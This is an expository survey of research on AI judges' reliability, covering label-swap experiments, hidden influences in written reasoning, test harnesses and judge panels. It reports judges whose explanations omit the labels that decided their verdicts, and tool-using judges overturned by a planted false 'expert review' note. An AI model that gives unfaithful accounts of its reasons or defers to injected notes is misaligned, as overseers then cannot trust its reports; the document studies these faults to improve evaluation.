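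A judge's explanation can also be true but leave out what caused the verdict. Suppose answer A is clearer, answer B is more complete, and the prompt labels A as the work of an expert. The judge would have picked B, but the label leads it to pick A "because it is clearer". A reviewer who compares the explanation with the two answers will find nothing wrong. To detect the label's influence, someone has to rerun the judge with only the label changed.

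Rule systems show the gap clearly because the causes of each decision are known exactly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact alone bars the family. Gemma 4 12B correctly cited the assets as the reason for the denial, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home. Changing the facts in one sufficient reason can reverse a denial only if that reason shares a fact with every other sufficient reason.

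The study covered 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On requests with several grounds for denial, 17,859 explanations fully covered one true reason, but in 37% of these, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision. The five frontier models' explanations allowed a reversal in 92% to 99% of cases. The models were explaining a rule system's decisions rather than their own verdicts, but a rubric that fails an answer for any unmet criterion creates the same problem. If the judge mentions only one of two unmet criteria, a model can revise the answer as instructed and fail again.

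### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested judges' explanations by attaching made-up labels to pairs of answers. One pair of labels dated Response 1 to 2025 and Response 2 to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the answers or their order. Other labels gave the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

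Six judges graded 100 pairs per dataset under each arrangement of labels, at temperature 0. One dataset, ELI5, has plain-language answers to factual questions, and the other, LitBench, has short pieces of creative writing. The judges returned the number of the better response and then a brief reason. The researchers report two measures:

- **Verdict shift rate:** how much the judge's choices change when the labels swap places.
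- **Cue acknowledgement rate:** the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label.

The paper describes the shift rate in two ways that don't match. Let *n*₊ be the number of pairs in which the judge's choice moves with a given label, *n*₋ the number in which it moves the opposite way, and *N* the number of pairs. The methods section defines the rate as the share of verdicts that change, and the captions of the results define it as a difference in how often the judge picks the first response:

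$$\text{share changed} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{N}, \qquad \text{difference} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

The published figures must be differences, because some are negative. An earlier study of two judges, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the underlying rates. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The difference is 30 points, but anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have changed, depending on how many changes cancelled out.

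These are the later study's results for creative writing. Shifts are in percentage points towards the newer date, the educated author, or the human source rather than a language model. "Named" is the acknowledgement rate.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: named | Education: shift | Education: named | Source: shift | Source: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 | 0% |
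| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Llama 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 | 0% |

A judge has no reason to mention a label that made no difference, so an acknowledgement rate well below 100% is not in itself a fault. But a judge that reports its reasons accurately should mention the label whenever it decided the verdict. Claude 3 Haiku changed at least 71 of 100 verdicts when the date labels swapped places, and in each of those pairs the labels must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. It should therefore have mentioned the date in at least 71 of its 200 explanations, or about 35%, but it mentioned the date in none of them.

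On factual answers, Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, yet its verdicts shifted by 32 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46%, and its verdicts shifted by 37 points. A judge can therefore mention a label without discounting it. A mention also doesn't prove that the label had an effect. On the same dataset, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its choices differed by only 3 points between the two arrangements.

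Across all the labels, the average shift was about 23 points on creative writing and 18 on factual answers, but judges acknowledged the labels on average only 2% and 10% of the time, respectively. Gender labels produced differences of only −6 to +4 points, and no judge mentioned them. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels, but the figures don't establish this, because a label that helped some answers and hurt as many others would also give a difference near zero.

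The date label may also be more relevant than the researchers assume, since a reader could reasonably suspect that a scientific explanation from 1950 is out of date. That argument is weaker for a short story, which had the largest shift from a date label. In either case, someone reading the judge's explanation would need to know that the date affected the verdict. The prompt asked only for a brief reason why the chosen response was better, which encourages comments on content. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about current models.

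### A definition of cue invariance

*Faithful or Fabricated?*, by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), extends the same idea from verdicts to explanations. Let *X* be the texts, *C* the cues that carry no evidence about their quality, *r* the judge's ranking and *e* its explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad E[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = E[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

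where *φ* is a measurable property of the explanation, such as its closeness to a description of one of the labels. Changing the labels must leave both the verdicts and the explanations the same on average. This is a minimum requirement. A judge could ignore every label and still misreport which part of the text decided its verdict.

The researchers had five small open judges compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. There were five conditions:

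- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 had the label of a language model and summary 2 that of older summarising software.
- **Flip:** the two labels swapped places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries had credible-looking badges that carried no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gave a verdict with the flipped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise it.

With a simple prompt, the judges never declared a tie. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 they preferred summary 1:

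| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have responded to the content of the labels. If they had favoured the language-model label, the flip condition should have moved their choices to summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. The labels may have brought out a preference for whichever summary came first, although the researchers say they randomised the order.

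In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. They may have changed some of them because they were asked a second time, since models often revise an answer when questioned. The experiment has no condition that repeats the question without new labels, so it can't rule this out.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a method they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts and no verdict. It then scores each summary from those notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. With this method, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels, and changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts in the reveal-after condition. Just telling the judge to consider the four criteria worked much less well. With that instruction, Gemma 2 9B declared 840 ties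 without labels but only 215 in the truth condition.

The many ties match the human check, but because the summaries in each pair are nearly equal, the test can't show whether the method still finds the better summary when one exists. A judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict in response to a cue, but it would be useless for choosing between summaries.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. For items whose verdict stayed the same, a program checked whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Explanations unrelated to the labels could score about 0.5 on this measure, and the highest score, from Mistral 7B, was about 0.43, so the results don't show that the judges adapted their explanations to fit the labels. The study also has no confidence intervals and covers only summaries and models with 7 to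 9 billion parameters.

### Models that reason before deciding

A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict may at least base the verdict on that reasoning. The reasoning can still leave out something that influenced the verdict, because the same influence can affect which arguments the model writes down.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models from 2025 that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. These decisions are verdicts with written reasoning, though not grades for answers. The researchers changed one detail of an application at a time and looked at the cases where the decision changed. They called an influence hidden if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases. Dismissing a fact from the application as "not a factor" counted as citing it, but just repeating the fact didn't.

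Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It didn't mention religion in either response. It described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The model answered each version only once, so some decisions may have changed through random variation, with no influence of religion to report.

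The models cited many of the other factors. In 83% of the factor-model pairs without a hidden bias, the researchers ruled the factor out because the model named it. The hidden effects in hiring were also small, about 3 to 5 points. Written reasoning was therefore informative about many influences in these tasks, but readers couldn't tell from it alone which ones it left out.

The newest evidence concerns judges with tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave these tools to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and had them decide whether another model had completed a task. Each judge graded every item three times without a note and three times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The researchers took the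 majority verdict from each set of three. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

In one case, the judge had to check whether a model had moved 200 rows into a new database. It confirmed that all 200 were there with and without the note, but failed the work when the note called it incomplete. Brown and colleagues found that the judge similarly stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful verdict changes and 75% of Opus 4.7's. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped checking too soon. Three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, sorted the changes into these categories.

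This fault is easier to spot than the one in the label experiments. A careful reader could not tell from Claude 3 Haiku's explanation that it had left out the date, but can see the contradiction when Opus 4.7 writes that the work is complete and then fails it. However, the study sorted the ways in which verdicts went wrong and did not count how often judges gave the note as their reason, so there is still little evidence on whether current judges name what influenced their verdicts.

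Requiring evidence also did less here than in the experiment on summaries. A checklist that made Sonnet 4.6 cite a specific observation for every criterion reduced harmful changes only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced them to 5%, though the researchers wrote it knowing what the false note would be. The warning also reduced the share of originally wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

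### Do explanations mislead human reviewers?

When people check a judge's verdicts, a convincing explanation could make them accept a wrong verdict. There is little direct evidence on this, because most of the relevant experiments had people check a model's answer to a question rather than its grade for someone else's answer.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the paper's own experiment, 19 students judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance.

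In another experiment, by contrast, explanations helped. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people a model's predictions on questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when they also saw the model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its predictions. The model alone got 60% right. With explanations, people also recovered from 47.5% of the model's wrong predictions, which was still under half but more than with any other kind of support. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question, unlike a question about outside facts, contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

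Experiments with models as the reviewers are larger, and their results are less reassuring. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation accompanied them. When a judge had first called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it still accepted the answer 36% to 39% of the time after such an explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text gave no support for the answer.

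Training on preference data may make this problem worse. Zhu and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through this training. They looked at wrong answers that model raters had accepted when shown the answer alone. Seeing the model's justification helped the raters catch 71.7% of these errors before the training and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that more fluent justifications hide the signs of a mistake.

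A judge's proposed verdict can influence a reviewer even without an explanation. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites research in which wrong labels from a model made human annotators less accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people under time pressure approve what the model proposes. Reviewers can avoid this influence by grading each item before they see the judge's verdict, but then the judge gives them no help with the grading.

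### What an explanation can still show

An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim the reader can check. For instance, anyone who repeats the addition in GPT-4's explanation of the bookstore question will see the mistake. An explanation can also reveal that the judge misread the question, for example if it fails the correct answer of $90 because "the novels are missing" when the question asks only what the three history books cost.

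A false claim in the judge's explanation is a good reason to reopen the verdict. If the claim is true, the check shows only that the judge found something accurate to write, which it could also have done for the opposite verdict.

Explanations are also useful as feedback if the evaluator asks for enough detail. In experiments by Arunkumar V, asking for every rule that caused a denial, rather than a short explanation, helped every open model that had room to improve. Model judges reviewing the explanations passed nearly all of them when asked whether the cited reasons were correct, including explanations that would leave an applicant who followed them still denied. A strong judge found these failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

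Reading many explanations together can suggest what to investigate. Jin and Chen, for example, found judges rejecting correct programs over requirements that the task didn't contain. An evaluator who finds this pattern can state in the prompt that no requirements apply beyond those in the task, have the judges grade the same programs again, and see whether the rejections stop.

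## Tests that expose a faulty judge

Rerunning a judge after one controlled change can reveal faults that its explanations leave out. Which faults depends on what the evaluator changes:

| Test | What a sound judge does | Fault it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical prompt | Gives the same verdict | Repeat noise | Any mistake the judge makes every time |
| Reword the instruction or swap the order of the answers | Makes the same choice | Prompt sensitivity | Any mistake the judge makes under every version |
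| Change an answer's layout, length or author label but not its quality | Gives the same grade | Bias | Biases towards features that nobody thought to change |
| Change an answer's quality, for example by inserting an error | Changes the grade | Blindness to errors | Excessive strictness, if every edit makes the answer worse |
| Grade items with known answers | Gives the known verdict | Plain error | The cause of the error, and errors on other kinds of item |

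A judge that always accepts $295 as the total in the bookstore question passes the first three tests. The fourth test changes the total in a correct answer from $280 to $295, and a judge that accepts both versions has missed the error. Giving the judge the $295 answer as an item with a known verdict reveals the same mistake more directly.

A judge that rejects every answer would catch every inserted error, so testers also need edits that turn bad answers into good ones. Noise alone changes some verdicts, so they must also compare the effect of any edit with the effect of rerunning the judge on the unchanged input, as JudgeSense does with ΔJSS.

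### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that builds tests of this kind for a given judge and benchmark. It works in four steps:

1. The software converts a sample of the benchmark into a common format.
2. A language model edits the sampled answers, and another model can check that each edit had the intended effect. A person can then accept, correct or reject each test case.
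3. The judge grades the edited answers.
4. The software reports how often the judge gave the expected grade.

Some edits change only the layout, wording or length. Others rewrite the answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. For benchmarks with a numerical scale, the software also generates new answers meant to deserve each score. A checking model grades every attempt, and the software retries any that miss their target at a higher temperature.

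Agent transcripts take more work to alter because a change to one message can contradict a later one. A planning model lists the messages to change, and an editing model rewrites them one at a time. A third model keeps a summary of the altered conversation so that later edits fit the earlier ones.

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four benchmarks. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, judges decide whether a response is unsafe. In PERSUADE, they score school essays from 1 to 6. AgentHarm has transcripts of agents that were given harmful tasks. GPT-4o mini edited the answers for the first three benchmarks, GPT-4o edited the AgentHarm transcripts, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the edits. When Gemini 3 Pro raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini did the checking instead, so it sometimes checked its own edits.

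The percentages below are averages over all the tests on a benchmark. The last two columns give results for AgentHarm, where Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning.

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | Inserted violations caught | Corrected transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
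| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of these judges, did best or nearly best on every benchmark. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly. In five of its six mistakes, Claude missed an inserted violation, while in four of its six, Gemini gave a failing grade to a transcript that the editors had corrected. The difference would matter to a safety tester, but it could be chance, since there were only 16 transcripts of each kind.

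Averaging over the four judges instead shows which tests they found hard:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Answer rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

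The FORTRESS result, in the last row, is the most worrying. The judges gave the right verdict on only half of the answers whose correct verdict had been reversed, and the worst judge was right on 30%.

Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do, but their figures don't establish this. The harness counts how often a judge gives the expected grade, and a judge can miss that grade for reasons unrelated to the edit. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score to 37.5% of unedited essays and 60% of paraphrased ones, though paraphrasing is unlikely to have improved their grading. To isolate an edit's effect, an evaluator has to compare a judge's grades for the same answer before and after the edit. Most of these tests also used only about ten items, so one changed verdict can move a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

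The test cases can also be faulty. Human reviewers accepted all the edits for three of the benchmarks, but they had to change 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts with inserted violations, mainly because the editing model's safety guardrails interfered with the edits. Without that review, the harness would have marked some judges wrong for passing transcripts that contained no real violation.

### Searching for unlisted biases

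The harness tests for faults that someone has already thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for others. Their method starts from seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and uses a second model, called the teacher, to find more:

1. For each pair of answers in RewardBench, the teacher picks a known bias at random and rewrites the worse answer to appeal to it, while trying to keep it wrong.
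2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. The program keeps the cases where it chose the worse answer.
3. The judge elaborates on each of these mistaken explanations.
4. The teacher reads the explanations, names biases that could account for them and merges duplicates.
5. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in another benchmark, JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list.

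The cycle then repeats with the longer list, up to four times. The biases it found include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. The judge's explanations only supply guesses, which the rewritten answers in the last step test.

With Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher, Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small judges. The error rates are for JudgeBench, and the last column is the average over all the biases accepted for that judge:

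| Judge | Biases accepted | Error rate, original answers | Error rate, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The number of biases is probably too high, because the method accepts a candidate after any rise in the error rate, however small. Qwen2.5 1.5B was almost guessing, so even a rewrite that only shuffled its guesses would raise its error rate about half the time. This may also partly explain why the search found fewer biases in stronger judges.

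Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations for the higher error rates, one of which was that the teacher had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. In a check by another model, the two answers in a pair agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, so accidental corrections can't account for most of the rise.

Length was the other possible explanation. On RewardBench, rewriting raised the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by about 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length, the rise was only 2.2 points. They take this as evidence that length isn't the main cause, even though most of the effect disappeared. Cutting an answer short can also make it look worse, which would hide a real bias, so the check doesn't settle the question. The experiment also lacks a control in which the teacher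 rewrites the answer without adding bias, so it can't rule out that judges prefer the teacher's more polished prose.

The researchers then used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept the 1,341 on which Qwen3 32B chose the wrong answer in both orders. Human reviewers removed 163 pairs whose two answers had the same outcome. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining 1,178 pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from ByteDance, on 20.4%. Biases found in a model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore also mislead much larger ones. The error rates don't show how often the biases would affect ordinary grading, because the pairs were selected after a judge had already graded them wrongly.

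Lai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preference pairs whose worse answers appealed to the discovered biases. Its error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, whereas training on the original pairs raised it to 20.6%.

No list of discovered biases is ever complete, and someone who wants undeserved marks can write answers that exploit whatever weaknesses remain.

### When the judge model is replaced

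Each of these test results applies only to the judge model tested, and developers replace their models often. If a contestant's score rises after the benchmark switches to a newer judge, the contestant may not have improved.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested how upgrading a judge model affects its grading. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on the same sets of answers. On three pairwise datasets, they tested whether accuracy changed with each move to the next size or release, using only the items for which both judges gave a readable grade. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant change in only two of the 18 comparisons, both between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B.

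Larger models weren't always more accurate. From the smallest Qwen3 to the largest, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, a broader set. None of the MiniMax upgrades changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable, because two judges can be equally accurate and disagree about which answers are good.

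The more accurate judges showed less bias, but they still showed some. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3 1.7B and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. An evaluator who upgrades the judge still has to repeat the swap test.

Effects of the surrounding software can also be mistaken for a change in the judge. When Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each item, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points. But their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't count these cases, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing the default verdicts. They recommend that evaluators publish the number of readable verdicts, the rule for unreadable ones, the result of the swap test and the correlation between judges' errors.

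*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a later experiment that found larger effects in three other upgrades. For each upgrade, the old and new judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and deliberately flawed proposals, in standard deviations.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% replaced | Separation, old judge | Separation, new judge |
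|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD higher | 37% | 1.88 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD lower (n.s.) | 39% | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD higher | 59% | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The new Qwen and Gemma judges separated good proposals from bad ones better than their predecessors did, but more than a third of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Some of that turnover is random variation between runs, because the judges ran at temperature 0.6. The rest makes it hard to compare this year's selection with last year's, even if the new judge is better.

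After the Mistral upgrade, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a fault that an average conceals. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, and on code reviews the judge still separated good work from bad.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If only the average has moved, a correction can map old scores onto new ones. If the order has changed, the old items need to be graded again, because no correction of that kind can change how the proposals rank. If the new judge gives almost every proposal the same score, they advise against using it with that prompt. They estimate that about 200 calls on proposals of known quality are enough to tell which case applies. They chose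 the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, and have since tried it on only two more upgrades.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, the extra votes mostly repeat the first.

The number of effective votes measures the overlap. For each item, give a judge 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that this error score has variance *v* for every judge and that any two judges' error scores have correlation *r*. For a panel of *n* judges, the variance of the average error score is

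$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[nv + n(n-1)rv\right] = \frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judges with the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Nine judges count as nine if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges would count as just under two.

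Asking the same judge again adds almost no information. Yang and colleagues sampled repeated verdicts from Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are equivalent to 5/4.8, or about 1.04, independent verdicts. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

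Judges from different developers should share fewer errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of statements by whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

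The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

effective votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3 32B, on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the panel reached about 94%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them (90.9%), so an evaluator who treated unanimity as proof would have accepted the 29 errors without checking.

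Ambiguous items don't explain most of the overlap in the panel's errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Some of the answers counted as errors may not be clearly wrong, though, since the annotators often disagreed too.

Choosing judges from different developers helped less than expected. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two judges from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

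On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Kohli used the same labels to identify that judge and to measure its accuracy, which makes it look slightly better than it is. An evaluator without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick.

### Larger panels and stronger judges

Two studies from September 2026 repeated the measurement with other panels. Li, Yu and Li used 32 judges and three of the same datasets in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026). By the formula above, the larger panels had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had.

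Li and colleagues point out that the number depends on what the panel is for. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, an evaluator may want the panel to reproduce those shares rather than pick the most common label. The 32 judges came as close to the human shares as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. Even an unlimited number of judges of the same kind would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

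In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested pairwise grading with five small open models, each run with two prompts. The ten resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 effective votes. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench pairs and were worth only 1.41 effective votes, although they came from different developers.

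Faulty labels may account for part of that correlation. When a benchmark's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. If two judges each err independently on 6% of items and 3% of the labels are wrong, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.29, even though their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, which made far more errors of their own. The strong judges were right about 92% of the time, so a few bad labels could make up a large share of their apparent mistakes.

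A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. On RewardBench, adding weaker judges to a group of six strong ones raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-judge panel reached 93.3% with only 1.41 effective votes. On a second dataset about safety, where the strong judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three-judge panel.

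When judges make correlated errors, counting their votes as separate observations makes a result look much more certain than it is. This happens, for example, if ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers from two models and an evaluator treats the 1,000 votes as independent. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench and applied two significance tests to each set. The test that counted every vote separately found a significant winner in 79% of the sets, while the test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. The difference was at most two percentage points for mathematics and precise instructions. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting pairs rather than votes.

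### The case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels of judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They found that, on six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different developers did better than one large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less bias towards the judges' own developers.

Kohli sees no contradiction, and describes the earlier comparison as one between a panel and the average individual judge. Kohli's own data support panels on that measure. The nine judges' error rates imply an average accuracy of 67.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points below the majority vote. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for an evaluator with no labels for the task. An evaluator with a few hundred labels can first check whether a single judge does better.

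*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, combined seven models with three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "colour: silver". Across 12,726 products, the majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, more often than any single judge. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

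Part of that success comes from how the researchers decided which labels were correct. Each product started with a label from the program that generated it. If the panel's majority vote matched that label, the researchers accepted it without review, and an expert decided only the remaining 11%. The panel was therefore right by definition on the other 89%, and any single judge that disagreed with it there was counted as wrong.

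The audit of accepted labels is better evidence. An expert checked 400 of them. The expert overturned none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed, and 12 of the 300 on which they had split. With no errors in 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below the 9.1% for unanimous verdicts in Kohli's experiment. The task probably explains much of the difference, because a judge can look up the colour in the product description, while people often disagree about whether one statement follows from another.

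The choice of judges on a panel also matters. At Amazon, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate judges that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose in all eight tests, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These gains are small and may not carry over to new data, because the researchers chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured accuracy.

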